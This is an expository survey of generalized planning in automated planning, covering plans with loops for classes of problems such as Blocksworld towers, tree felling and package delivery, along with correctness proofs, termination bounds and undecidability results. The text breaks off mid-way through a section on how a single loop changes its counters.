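# Generalized planning: plans with loops that solve whole classes of problems, and what can be proved about them

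## What a generalized plan is and what makes one correct

Generalized planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that works out which actions to take from a description of what each one does. An ordinary planner takes one problem and returns one sequence of actions. A generalized planner looks for a single plan, usually a short program with loops and branches, that solves a whole class of problems, such as towers of blocks of any height or delivery rounds with any number of crates. Running the program takes no search, so a tower of a thousand blocks needs no more planning than a tower of three. Finding the program is hard, and so is showing that it works on problems nobody has tried.

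### Planning one problem at a time

Most work on generalized planning builds on classical planning. *A review of generalized planning* (Jiménez, Segovia-Aguas and Jonsson, 2019) gives three assumptions of classical planning: the world has finitely many states and the planner sees the current one completely, every action has exactly one outcome, and the goal concerns only the last state reached. A state is a set of facts. Each fact is a predicate, such as "on", filled in with objects, so `on(b2,b1)` means that block b2 rests on block b1. Any fact not in the set is false. In an example from *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024), a dog is clean if the state does not list it as dirty.

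The usual toy example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time between towers and a table. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) uses a tower with b1 on the table, b2 on b1 and b3 on top. With an extra fact for the empty hand, the state is

`{on(b3,b2), on(b2,b1), clear(b3), ontable(b1), empty}`

where "clear" means that nothing rests on the block. Actions come from action schemas, which are templates with variables in place of objects. The schema for lifting one block off another looks like this:

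```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (empty))))
```

Putting objects in for the variables gives a particular action $a$, for instance `unstack(b3,b2)`. The action is applicable in a state $s$ when $s$ contains all of its preconditions, $pre(a) \subseteq s$. Its effects split into the facts it deletes and the facts it adds, and the next state is

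$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

The other three Blocksworld schemas are put-down (onto the table), stack (onto another block) and pick-up (from the table). The notation above is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998 and is the input language of the International Planning Competition. PDDL splits a problem into a domain, which contains the predicates and action schemas, and an instance, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal.

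A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, with each action applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. If the goal here is `clear(b1)`, one plan is `unstack(b3,b2)`, `put-down(b3)`, `unstack(b2,b1)`, which ends with b2 in the hand and nothing on b1.

### One plan for every tower

Adding a fourth block, b4, on top makes the old plan fail at its first step, because b3 is no longer clear and `unstack(b3,b2)` is not applicable. Rewriting the plan as "move the top block to the table, twice" removes its dependence on block names, but it still moves only two blocks, and the new tower has three blocks above b1.

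A fixed sequence of actions can sometimes solve a few problems of different sizes. Jiménez and colleagues describe versions of unstack and put-down that take no arguments and whose effects depend on the current state, so that surplus actions do no harm. With these, three rounds of "unstack, put-down" take apart a tower of two, three or four blocks. They are not enough for a tower of five, and any finite sequence is too short for some tower.

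What works at every height is a loop. Writing x for the block to be cleared:

```
while x is not clear:
    let b be the clear block above x
    move b to the table
```

"Move to the table" stands for an unstack followed by a put-down. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2010) open *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning* with a similar plan, a one-line loop that moves clear blocks to the table until every block is there. They point out that when actions are deterministic, simulating such a loop on an instance produces an ordinary action sequence for that instance. For their loop, this takes time linear in the number of blocks, whereas a classical planner may in the worst case need time exponential in the number of objects.

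That comparison matters because a classical planner is trivially a generalized plan, since it eventually returns a solution to any solvable instance. A more specific plan is meant to reduce the computation needed for each new instance, but it usually has a narrower scope. The block-clearing loop, for example, can't build a tower. Some domains also have no compact program, and in the worst case each instance needs its own solution. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn* names the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban as a domain where learning a nearly perfect compact policy is hard or impossible.

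### The same solution as a controller and as a policy

Programs are one common form of generalized plan. Another is the finite-state controller, a small graph of control states in which the current control state and the latest observation determine the next action. If the robot starts with an empty hand and can observe only whether x is clear, two control states are enough.

| Control state | Observation | Action | Next control state |
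|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | x is clear | stop | none |
| q0 | x is not clear | unstack the clear block above x | q1 |
| q1 | either | put the held block on the table | q0 |

The control state here records whether the hand is full, because the observation does not reveal it.

A policy over features needs no memory, because it reads what it needs from the state. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give one for this very task. It uses two features: H, which is true when the hand holds a block, and n, the number of blocks above x. There are two rules:

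- if H is false and n > 0, make H true and decrease n;
- if H is true, make H false and leave n as it is.

The rules describe how the features should change rather than naming actions, and they allow any action that produces the change. The rule for a full hand therefore lets the robot put the block anywhere that is not above x, either on the table or on another tower. The policy also works when the robot starts out holding a block, whereas the controller shown in the table would attempt an inapplicable unstack.

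A small change to such rules can let the robot loop forever. Bonet and Geffner consider a variant in which the rule for a full hand lets n change in any way. The robot may then repeatedly pick up the top block and put it back where it was.

### A list of instances or a description of a class

Authors differ on what "every problem" means. Jiménez and colleagues define a generalized planning problem as a finite set of classical instances with some common structure, and a solution as a plan whose execution solves each of them. Some definitions require the instances to share a PDDL domain. Others also require the same facts and ground actions, in which case a two-block instance can be included with a four-block one by setting every fact about the missing blocks to false. *GenePlan* (2026), which evolves planning programs with a large language model, still uses the finite definition for tasks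 that share a domain.

Hu and De Giacomo (2011), in *Generalized Planning*, require the problems to have much less in common. The problems need to share only the actions an agent can take and the observations it can make. In their example, a robot in a row of cells must reach the last one, and the plan is "move right until you see that you have arrived". This plan solves both a row of three cells and a row of five, even though their state spaces differ. They define a plan as a function from the history of observations to the next action or to "stop". A plan solves a set of problems, finite or infinite, if it stops in a goal state in each one.

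Hu and De Giacomo show that, for a finite set of problems, one can always decide whether a generalized plan exists. They combine the problems into a single classical problem, in which each state contains the current state of every original problem and each action contains one action for every original problem. As long as two of the original problems have produced the same observations, they must receive the same action. The combined problem has a solution exactly when the generalized problem does. When the problems are written in a compact notation such as PDDL, deciding this is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

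The plan this construction produces is a tree of branches. For towers of two, three and four blocks, it would be a series of nested tests ("if x is still not clear, move another block") with no loop. So a plan that solves every problem in a finite set need not solve larger ones, such as a tower of five blocks.

Infinitely many instances cannot be listed, so they have to be described. Srivastava and colleagues do this with the domain and two logical formulas, one that the initial states must satisfy and one that the goal states must satisfy. In their delivery example, the initial formula requires at least one truck, with all trucks and crates at the dock, and the goal formula requires every crate to be delivered. Neither formula specifies the number of crates. Their logic is first-order logic plus transitive closure, an operator that can define "somewhere above" in terms of "directly on".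 The block-clearing loop depends on the "above" relation, which plain first-order logic cannot define for towers of arbitrary height.

Many recent papers use a hybrid definition. For example, *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) defines a problem as a finite training set and a possibly infinite test set from the same domain. The method uses only the training set to produce a plan, but the plan must solve every solvable instance in the test set and detect the unsolvable ones.

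### Three ways to fail

A generalized plan is correct for a class of problems if, on every instance in the class, each action is applicable when the plan reaches it, the plan terminates, and the final state satisfies the goal. Where the plan leaves a choice open, as "some other tower" does above, Srivastava and colleagues require it to succeed under every possible choice.

The block-clearing loop can fail in each respect separately. If it moves "the block directly on x" instead of "the clear block above x", the action is inapplicable whenever two or more blocks stand above x. If the robot can put blocks back on the tower, the loop may never end. If two conditional moves replace the loop, the plan always stops but leaves x covered when more than two blocks stand above it. Jiménez and colleagues list these failures and add one that mostly affects policies, which is reaching a state where no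 rule applies and the plan has no next action.

Bonet and Geffner state as a theorem that a policy solves an instance exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic. A state the policy can reach is a dead end if no sequence of actions leads from it to a goal, and alive if it is neither a goal nor a dead end. A policy is closed if it gives a move in every alive state, safe if it never reaches a dead end, and acyclic if it can never run forever. These properties are sufficient because an acyclic policy must eventually stop. The state where it stops is not alive, since the policy is closed, and not a dead end, since the policy is safe, so it must be a goal. A policy solves a class of instances exactly when it has all three properties on every instance in the class.

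A short argument shows that the block-clearing loop is correct. If x is not clear, there is a block above it, and because the tower is finite, it has a clear top block that the hand can lift. Each pass of the loop moves that block to the table, which lowers the number of blocks above x by one. This number cannot fall below zero, so the loop ends, and it ends only when x is clear.

Generalized plans with loops can express arbitrary programs, so whether one terminates is undecidable in general (the proof comes with the methods that extract loops from examples). Srivastava and colleagues observe that the problem is easier if every instance has only finitely many reachable states, as in Blocksworld. One can then run the plan on a given instance, record the situations visited, and report an endless loop as soon as a situation repeats. This checks only one instance at a time and cannot cover infinitely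 many, so much of the field works with restricted kinds of problem or plan where termination has a checkable proof.

### Coverage, finite-set guarantees and class-wide guarantees

Claims that a plan "generalizes" can rest on three quite different sorts of evidence, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Coverage is the share of test instances that a plan solves. For an exact version, Srivastava and colleagues divide the number of instances with n objects that the plan solves by the number with n objects that are solvable, then take the limit of this ratio as n grows. Jiménez and colleagues remark that computing it is often intractable because it means solving large sets of planning tasks, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample. Even a limit of 100% allows failures at every size, provided their share of the solvable instances shrinks to zero.

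A finite-set guarantee means that a plan has been shown to be correct on each of the finitely many instances that a method received. It is often easy to establish, since running the plan on each instance is enough. The six-action sequence described earlier has this guarantee for towers of two, three and four blocks. It would also reach 100% coverage on a test set drawn from those heights, even though it fails on a tower of five, where it leaves two blocks stacked.

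A class-wide guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a plan is correct on every instance of an infinite class. The argument above for the block-clearing loop is a small example.

Plans guaranteed to work only on a finite set of instances often turn out to be correct in general. In *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2023) search for programs that solve every instance in a small input set. They report that in several domains a few random instances were enough to yield a program that solves the infinite class, and they also validated their programs on large random instances. This is probably because a short program has little room to treat its training instances as special cases. Bonet and Geffner describe an earlier method that picks the simplest features compatible with its training instances. They expect the resulting policy to generalize,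 but say that nothing guarantees it and leave the proof to a person who analyses the policy by hand.

### Why the class needs a formal description

The short proof above assumed that going up from x eventually leads to a top block, but no PDDL file contains this fact. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024) point out in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* that a PDDL domain permits an initial state in which block A rests on B and B rests on A. If the loop runs on that instance with A as x, neither A nor any block above it is clear, so the program has no action to take. The statement "this loop clears any block in any Blocksworld instance" is therefore false if "any instance" means anything that fits the PDDL domain.

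No plan could solve that instance. Limiting the claim to solvable instances would exclude it, but a proof would first have to establish which instances are solvable. In practice, people leave out the cyclic towers by unspoken convention or mention them in English, and neither is formal enough for a proof to start from. A finite list of instances would be formal enough, but Grundke and colleagues note that theoretical results become trivial for such a list.

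To fix this, they add legality axioms to the domain, logical rules that derive a special fact, "legal", from the initial state when the instance belongs to the class. For a fixed domain, testing legality takes time polynomial in the size of the instance. If the axioms may also refer to an arbitrary ordering of the objects, they can express every property of initial states that is decidable in polynomial time. The description also specifies a common form of goal, which a PDDL domain leaves open and a generalized plan nearly always depends on. Grundke and colleagues suggest that such a description might make it feasible to verify a generalized plan automatically across an entire domain. Some work from 2026 instead describes the class in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

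A formal description can itself be wrong. In *Verifinsta*, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026) present a tool that checks whether an instance belongs to a described class. It removes all actions, makes "legal" the goal, and hands the result to a planner, which can then succeed only with the empty plan. They ran it on 1,688 instances from nine domains of the planning competition's 2023 learning track. At first it rejected 127 of the 188 instances in a domain about making sandwiches for children, mostly because the description wrongly tied the number of bread portions to the number of sandwiches, while the competition's generator tied it to the number of children. After corrections, the tool accepted 1,560 instances, rejected 13, and ran out of time or memory on 115. One of the rejected instances listed a floor tile as clear although a robot was blocking it.

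A proof about a whole class of problems covers exactly the instances that satisfy the class's description. If the description is too narrow, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover some of the problems people want to solve.

### Before 2005

Research on reusable plans is nearly as old as research on planning. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, took plans made by STRIPS, the planner of a mobile robot at Stanford Research Institute, and replaced their constants with parameters. A plan for pushing one particular box through one particular door became a "macro" for any suitable box and door, but the number of steps stayed fixed. Loops, in the form of recursion, came from program synthesis, which extracts a program from a proof that its specification can be met. Manna and Waldinger (1986), in *How to Clear a Block*, treated planning as this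 kind of deduction, using the same example as this section. Their plan clears a block by first clearing the block directly on top of it and then moving that block to the table. The proof is by induction, and even this simple task required what they call challenging generalizations, because the obvious statement was too weak to serve as its own induction hypothesis and had to be replaced by a stronger one. Magnusson and Doherty (2008), in *Deductive Planning with Inductive Loops*, note that Manna and Waldinger did not suggest how a machine might find the stronger statement. Other researchers used learning from solved examples. Khardon (1999) learned policies made of rules whose variables match objects in the current state, and Winner and Veloso (2003) learned domain-specific planners, which are programs with branches, loops and variables.

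## Felling a tree of unknown thickness: problems with one unknown number

An agent has an axe and a tree. Each chop takes one unit off the tree's thickness, and the tree falls when no thickness is left. The agent doesn't know how thick the tree is. It can only look, which reveals whether the tree is up or down. As with towers of blocks, no fixed number of actions is enough, but a loop works for every thickness:

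```
repeat:
    look
    if the tree is down, exit
    otherwise chop
```

Earlier work on loops mostly relied on theorem proving, which generates and verifies a plan at once, as in Manna and Waldinger's proof for clearing a block. KPLANNER, the planner Levesque describes in *Planning with Loops* (2005), generates a plan first and verifies it afterwards. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) credits this work with the first clear account of why plans with loops are worth computing by AI planning methods, and why computing them is hard.

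### What the loop has to achieve

KPLANNER builds on a definition of correctness that Levesque had proposed earlier. *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* (Belle, 2022) restates it as the requirement that, from every state the agent initially considers possible, the plan must terminate in a state where the goal holds. An agent that believes the thickness is between one and ten must cover ten cases, while an agent that knows only that the tree is standing must cover infinitely many.

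This definition tracks the actual state of the world, whereas many planners of the time tracked the agent's beliefs. They treated a look as an event with two possible outcomes and required the plan to reach the goal whichever outcomes occurred. Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty*, proved that this requirement rules out the tree-felling loop. They represented all possible executions of a plan as one branching diagram, with finitely many branches at each point. If the plan always reaches the goal, every path through the diagram is finite. König's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees, then implies that the whole diagram is finite, so the plan has a maximum number of actions. The tree-felling loop has no such maximum.

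The problem arises because the agent's belief doesn't record its progress. Let n be the number of chops the tree still needs. The agent starts out believing that n is one of {1, 2, 3, …}. After a chop, the possibilities are {0, 1, 2, …}. If the agent looks and the tree is still up, they are {1, 2, 3, …} again. The real tree is one unit thinner, but the belief is the same as before, so in the model the tree could stay up forever. The same beliefs would fit an agent whose tree might be metal and never fall. Sardina and colleagues show that a slightly different definition, based on world states, does accept plans with loops. Each tree then needs finitely many chops, even though no single number is enough for all trees.

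### Build for a small value, test on a larger one

A problem for KPLANNER has one planning parameter, a number that is unknown at planning time and has no upper limit. In the tree-felling problem, it is the number of chops needed. KPLANNER uses a small value of the parameter to generate a plan and a larger one to test it.

Suppose the small value is one, so that the tree needs at most one chop. A plan without a loop is then enough: look, chop if the tree is up, look again and stop. The second look puts the agent in the same position as the first, since it must again choose between stopping and chopping. Merging the second look with the first gives the loop shown above. The planner then tests this loop on values up to the larger one, say 100. Testing a plan takes little computation compared with generating one, because the planner only has to run it. If the plan fails, the planner has to search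 for another.

Passing the test guarantees only that the plan works for the finite set of values tested, and a plan with a hundred nested looks and no loop would also pass. Even a plan with a loop can fail on larger values if the problem changes beyond the tested range, for example if the axe breaks on its 150th stroke.

Caldon and Martin (2007), in *Learning a Plan in the Limit*, give an example of a plan that looks general but isn't. An agent must sort all the blocks in a bag into at least two piles of at least two blocks each. Shown a bag of 20, it might produce a loop that deals one block to each of four piles and then checks whether the bag is empty. The same loop works for 40 blocks, but with 15 it gets stuck in the fourth round because there is no sixteenth block to deal. Dealing to five piles works for 15, 20 and 40 but fails for 12. Caldon and Martin liken KPLANNER, which generalizes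 from two examples, to a fragment of a broader procedure that revises its plan whenever a new example refutes it. Such a procedure can settle on a correct plan after finitely many revisions, but in general it can't detect that it has done so, because the next example might always force another revision.

KPLANNER also had trouble with speed. In *FIP*, Fu, Bastani and colleagues (2008) tested it on the omelette problem, in which an agent must collect a certain number of good eggs in a bowl. When the agent tries to break an egg, the egg may be good, it may be bad and force the agent to empty the bowl, or it may stay shut. They report that KPLANNER could not produce a plan for five or more eggs in over three weeks. They were developing a competing planner, but the figure is plausible for a method that searches through possible plans. In their solution for two eggs, each good egg has its own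 loop, so the plan gets longer with every egg required, and the number of candidate plans grows much faster than their length.

### When a finite test is a proof

The plan with a hundred nested looks passes its test because it is as long as the test. A finite test could therefore be conclusive if it accounted for the plan's size and if nothing about the problem could change at large values. In *A Correctness Result for Reasoning about One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, Hu and Levesque (2010) define a class of "one-dimensional" problems and prove that finitely many checks are enough for them. They write plans as finite-state automata (FSA plans), which are essentially the finite-state controllers described earlier.

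Hu and De Giacomo give a simplified version of the definition. A state consists of a number n, which counts the entities still to be dealt with (chops, crates, pieces of rubbish), and m properties that are each true or false. A class of instances is one-dimensional if it meets these conditions:

- All instances start with the same truth values and differ only in the initial n.
- An action lowers n by one or leaves it unchanged. As long as n is above zero, the effects of the action do not depend on how large n is.
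- The agent can't tell one positive n from another by observation.
- The goal requires n to be zero, possibly with conditions on the m properties.

Now take a plan with l control states. If it solves the instances that start with n = 0, 1, 2, …, N, where

$$N = l \cdot 2^m + 1,$$

then it solves every instance in the class.

The tree-felling plan needs only one control state if the agent sees after each chop whether the tree is down. There are no other properties to track, so m = 0 and N = 2. Running the plan on trees that need zero, one and two chops therefore proves it correct for all trees. If the agent must also put its axe away at the end, the plan needs a second control state and the problem gains one property ("the axe is away"), which raises N to 5. The bound grows quickly with the number of properties. A plan with five control states for a problem with ten properties must be checked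 for every value of the unknown number up to 5,121.

The proof is a counting argument. When the plan runs on the instance that starts at N, n falls one unit at a time, so it takes N different positive values before reaching zero. The control state and the m truth values can combine in only $l \cdot 2^m$ ways, one fewer than the number of positive values. Some combination must therefore be present when n first reaches two different positive values, once after dropping by u and again after dropping by u + v. While n is positive, neither the plan nor the effects of its actions depend on how large n is. The plan therefore repeats the same cycle for as long as enough units remain, reducing n by v each time.

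An instance that starts at some k larger than N is in the repeated combination after one round of the cycle, with k − u − v units left. The instance that starts at k − v reaches the same combination, with the same number of units left, when it first enters the cycle. From there the two runs are identical, so the plan solves k exactly when it solves k − v. Repeating this step brings the starting number down to N or below, where the check has already shown that the plan works.

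This argument depends on every condition in the definition. If the agent could distinguish a hundred remaining chops from ninety-nine, a plan could behave differently at that point. If actions could raise n, it would no longer be guaranteed to fall steadily to zero. Hu and De Giacomo treat their robot in a row of cells as a one-dimensional problem, with n as the distance to the last cell, but the robot can also move left, which increases n. Strictly, their simplified definition excludes this action. The theorem still applies to the plan "move right until you arrive", because that plan never moves left.

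Felling the tree and then planting one sapling for every chop is clearly outside the class. The agent would have to remember how many chops it had made, a second unbounded number that m true-or-false properties can't store. When a plan has several counters that can rise and fall, no algorithm can decide in general whether it ends. Srivastava and colleagues had to work around this limit in *Computing Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*.

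### From a few solved instances to a loop

Hu and Levesque turned the theorem into a practical verification algorithm and built a planner around it. They report that the planner efficiently generates provably correct plans for one-dimensional problems. These include felling trees and versions of delivering crates and collecting rubbish. The planner keeps Levesque's scheme of generating a plan and then testing it, but for these problems a plan that passes the test is guaranteed to work on every instance of the problem.

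We can use the theorem to check an existing plan, but it doesn't tell us how long to search before concluding that no plan exists. Hu and De Giacomo settled this by proving a stronger result, that a simplified one-dimensional problem has a plan exactly when a single plan solves all the instances that start with n = 0, 1, …, $2^m$. Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not depend on the size of the plan.

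Their proof also shows how to build the loop. We first solve the finite set of instances, for example through the combined classical problem described earlier, to get a branching plan without loops. We then run this plan on the largest instance, where n takes $2^m + 1$ values, from $2^m$ down to zero. Since there are only $2^m$ combinations of truth values, two points in the run must have the same combination. We redirect the step that leads into the later point back to the earlier one, and discard the branches that followed the later point. On larger instances, the plan repeats this loop until the remaining number is small enough for the original branches to solve the rest.

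For the tree, m is zero and the largest instance needs one chop. The plan "chop if the tree is up, then stop" works for thicknesses zero and one. Sending the agent back to the start after the chop turns this plan into the general loop. This is the same folding step as before, but here Hu and De Giacomo prove that the resulting plan works for every thickness.

The method can take a lot of computation, since with 20 properties the finite set already contains more than a million instances. Hu and De Giacomo show that the simplified problem can be solved with exponential memory. For Hu and Levesque's original class, which is somewhat larger, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of doubly exponential time. Hu and De Giacomo also show that an iterative search procedure that Hu and Levesque published in 2009 always terminates on the simplified problems and finds a plan whenever one exists. Its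 worst case is also doubly exponential, but it tries simple plans first, which Hu and De Giacomo expect to work well in practice.

### When the axe can miss

So far, every chop has removed one unit. Suppose instead that each chop removes one unit with probability one half and otherwise leaves the tree unchanged. The loop still seems to be the right plan, but "correct" now has several possible meanings.

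Belle shows that Levesque's definition is too weak when applied unchanged to such actions, because it then requires only that one execution succeed. "Swing once and stop" would count as correct for a tree of thickness one, even if the axe hit only once in a thousand strokes. Belle instead treats termination and reaching the goal as separate requirements, each of which can hold on all runs or with some probability. A further variant requires the plan to end within a fixed number of steps.

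The faulty axe shows that a plan can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. In one infinite run every stroke misses, so not every run of the loop ends. That run has probability zero, however, and the loop fells a tree of any finite thickness with probability one. A plan that gives up after ten strokes always ends. It fells a tree of thickness one in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, but a tree of thickness ten in only one case out of 1,024, because all ten strokes must hit. No fixed limit on the number of strokes gives a decent chance of success for every tree.

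Many planners avoid the infinite run by assuming fairness, which means that an action executed infinitely often produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. Under this assumption the axe must eventually hit. Plans that are sure to reach the goal under fairness are called strong cyclic, and they are the usual solution when actions have several outcomes and the agent can see which one occurred. Belle points out that the assumption is less helpful for robots with continuous errors. A robot told to move two units may move 2.1 or 1.83. The possible distances are uncountable, and even an infinite run can include only countably many, so fairness can't ensure that any particular distance ever occurs. Belle proves that in some domains with random outcomes no plan can satisfy the goal with certainty, which leaves only probabilistic requirements.

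Treszkai and Belle (2019), in *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains*, present a method for finding plans that meet requirements of this kind. They define a controller's total likelihood of termination (LTER) as the sum of the probabilities of all runs that stop. Its total likelihood of goal termination (LGT) includes only the runs that stop in a goal state. For example, a user can ask for a controller with an LTER of at least 80% and an LGT of at least 60%.

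Their algorithm, PANDOR, extends an earlier search method for controllers. The earlier method simulates a partial controller and, whenever the controller has no action for the current observation, picks an action and a next control state. It backtracks if a run returns to an earlier combination of control state and world state. This makes sense when actions are deterministic, because such a run will repeat forever. But a missed stroke also leaves everything unchanged, so the method would reject every controller that tries again. Treszkai and Belle prove that this earlier method reports failure whenever every possible controller has at least one looping run. It also reports failure if every controller has some run that can't be extended to the goal, as when the agent must flip a coin and one side leads to a dead end.

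PANDOR tolerates failed runs and accounts for loops by their probability. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the LGT of the current controller. Each run that reaches the goal raises the lower bound, and each run that fails reduces the upper bound. The algorithm returns the controller once the lower bound reaches the required level and abandons it once the upper bound falls short. For the faulty axe and a tree of thickness one, each stroke leads to the goal with probability ½ and back to the start with probability ½. The total is

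$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = \frac{1/2}{1 - 1/2} = 1,$$

and PANDOR computes it with a division of this form, without simulating the repetitions one by one. It also has to recognise loops with no way out. That is easy if a single loop returns to its start with certainty. It is harder if two loops each have a probability below one but every exit from one leads into the other.

Treszkai and Belle prove that PANDOR is sound and complete. Any controller it returns meets the required level, and it finds such a controller whenever one exists within the permitted number of control states. The required level can be 99.9%, for example, but not 100%. The guarantee is also limited to a single problem with finitely many states and known probabilities, so using PANDOR on the tree would require fixing a maximum thickness in advance. Hu and Levesque's theorem needs no such maximum, but it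 requires every stroke to have a predictable effect.

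## Loops extracted from example plans, and counters that show when they end

Hu and Levesque's theorem covers problems with one unknown number, but a delivery problem usually has several, such as the number of packages at each depot. For these problems, some researchers start from an ordinary plan for one small instance, which a classical planner can usually find. A plan for five packages probably does much the same thing five times, so a program can look for the repetition and turn it into a loop. It is harder to work out for which other instances the loop ends at the goal.

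### Matching steps

*LoopDISTILL* (Winner and Veloso, 2007) finds loops by comparing the steps of a plan. It first records which steps depend on which, then searches for groups of steps that contain the same actions, linked in the same way, and differ only in the object they handle. For example, if a plan loads two boxes into a truck, the algorithm replaces the two matching steps with a while loop that loads any box the goal requires to be in the truck.

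The algorithm learned a program from one small example about a rocket. The program loads every object bound for the destination, flies there and unloads everything. It solved problems with more than 60,000 objects in under a minute on an 800-megahertz computer, far beyond what the general-purpose planners in the comparison could manage. But all the test problems, like the example, had one rocket and two locations. Given two rockets and objects bound for two different places, the program would deliver to only one of the places and then end.

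Winner and Veloso give no way to tell in advance which instances a learned program solves. If a step cannot be applied when the program runs, or the program ends without reaching the goal, a general-purpose planner takes over and they add its solution to the program.

### Replaying a plan with merged objects

Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, in *Learning Generalized Plans Using Abstract Counting* (2008), compare states instead of steps. Take a truck that carries one package at a time from location L1 to location L2. For five packages, the example plan might be:

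```
load p1, drive to L2, unload p1, drive to L1,
load p2, drive to L2, unload p2, drive to L1,
... and the same for p3, p4 and p5
```

The truck never returns to an earlier state, because every trip leaves one fewer package at L1. But the states look alike if we ignore which package is which and don't count beyond one. Srivastava and colleagues define an object's role as the set of properties it has, so "package waiting at L1" and "package at L2" are different roles. They merge objects with the same role into a summary object, which stands for one or more objects.

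This merging is called canonical abstraction and comes from TVLA, a tool that analyses computer programs without running them. With $a$ properties there are at most $2^a$ roles, so an abstract state contains at most $2^a$ objects, however many packages the instance has. The number of abstract states is therefore finite, and a long enough plan must repeat one of them.

Merging objects loses some information about how they are related. If each package has its own destination, the statement "this package's destination is that shop" is true for some pairs of packages and shops and false for others. For the merged package and the merged shop, it has a third truth value, ½, which means "unknown".

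Aranda, the planner built by Srivastava and colleagues, replays the example plan on these abstract states. They named it after an Australian people whose language, they write, had names for numbers only up to two. Before each loading action, Aranda takes one package out of the summary object, which leaves either no packages there or at least one. Aranda follows the case that matches the real run with five packages. The example does not handle the other case.

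Whenever the truck is back at L1, the states are as follows:

| Trips made | Packages at L1 | Packages at L2 | Abstract state at L1 | Abstract state at L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | one or more | none |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | one or more | exactly one |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | one or more | one or more |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | one or more | one or more |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | one or more | one or more |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | none | one or more |

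After four trips, only one package is waiting, but the abstract state still has "one or more" packages waiting because Aranda computes it from the previous abstract state. The abstract states after two and three trips are identical, and the same action follows both, so Aranda forms a loop between them.

The resulting plan makes two trips and then repeats the trip in a loop. It leaves the loop when it selects the last package, then makes one more trip to deliver it. If the loop runs $l$ times, the plan delivers $l + 3$ packages, so the five-package example corresponds to $l = 2$. Srivastava and colleagues report the same condition for a slightly harder problem, where Aranda learned from a plan that delivered five items to two different places. The learned plan does not apply to one or two items. Srivastava and colleagues note that the extra trips could be folded back into the loop in all their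 examples.

### Actions as arithmetic

A repeated abstract state does not prove that a loop ends. The agent felling a tree had the same belief after every unsuccessful look, even though the tree was getting thinner. In the delivery problem, the missing information is the number of objects in each role. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012), in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, work out how each action changes these numbers:

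| Action | Waiting at L1 | In the truck at L1 | In the truck at L2 | Unloaded at L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| load | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| drive to L2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| unload | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| drive to L1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whole trip | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Over a whole trip, the changes inside the truck cancel out. If r1 is the number of packages waiting at L1 and r2 the number unloaded at L2, the loop comes down to this:

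```
while r1 > 0:
    r1 = r1 - 1
    r2 = r2 + 1
```

This is an abacus program, a model of computation from 1961. An abacus program has a fixed set of registers, each containing a non-negative integer, and two kinds of instruction. An increment adds 1 to a register and continues at a given instruction. A decrement jumps to one instruction if the register is zero; otherwise it subtracts 1 and jumps to another.

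### Why no test works for every loop

No algorithm can decide, for every abacus program and all starting values, whether the program halts. Srivastava and colleagues rely on an older result that abacus programs are as powerful as Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

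Two registers are enough to store the tape. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, one register can hold everything to the left of the current cell as a binary number L. The other holds the rest, read backwards, as a binary number R, so the current cell is R's last digit. When the machine moves one cell to the right, R's last digit moves to the end of L. This means halving R (rounding down), doubling L and adding the digit to L.

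An abacus program can double L and halve R with loops like the one for deliveries. To double L, it empties L one unit at a time, adds 2 to a spare register for each unit, and then moves the total back. To halve R, it removes units in pairs and adds 1 to the spare register for each pair. A leftover unit means the digit was 1. So for every Turing machine there is an abacus program that halts exactly when the machine does.

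Suppose some algorithm could decide halting for every program. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When we give D its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

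Srivastava and colleagues prove that plans with loops can simulate abacus programs, so the same limit applies to plans. Checking for repeated states can show whether a plan ends on a single instance, but not whether it ends on every instance in a class. A plan could simulate a Turing machine, use up an object at each step, and loop forever if the machine halts before the objects run out. Such a plan ends on every instance if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

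### What one loop does to its counters

The delivery loop is still easy to analyse, because every repetition changes the counters by the same amounts. If r1 starts at 7 and r2 at 2, the loop runs seven times and leaves r1 at 0 and r2 at 9. In general, it runs as many times as there are packages at L1 at the start, and r2 ends at the sum of the two starting values.

Srivastava and colleagues extend this calculation to any loop that consists of a single cycle of instructions. Let $R^0$ be the list of starting values and $\Delta$ the list of total changes in one repetition. After $l$ repetitions, the registers contain

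$$R^l = R^0 + l\,\Delta.$$

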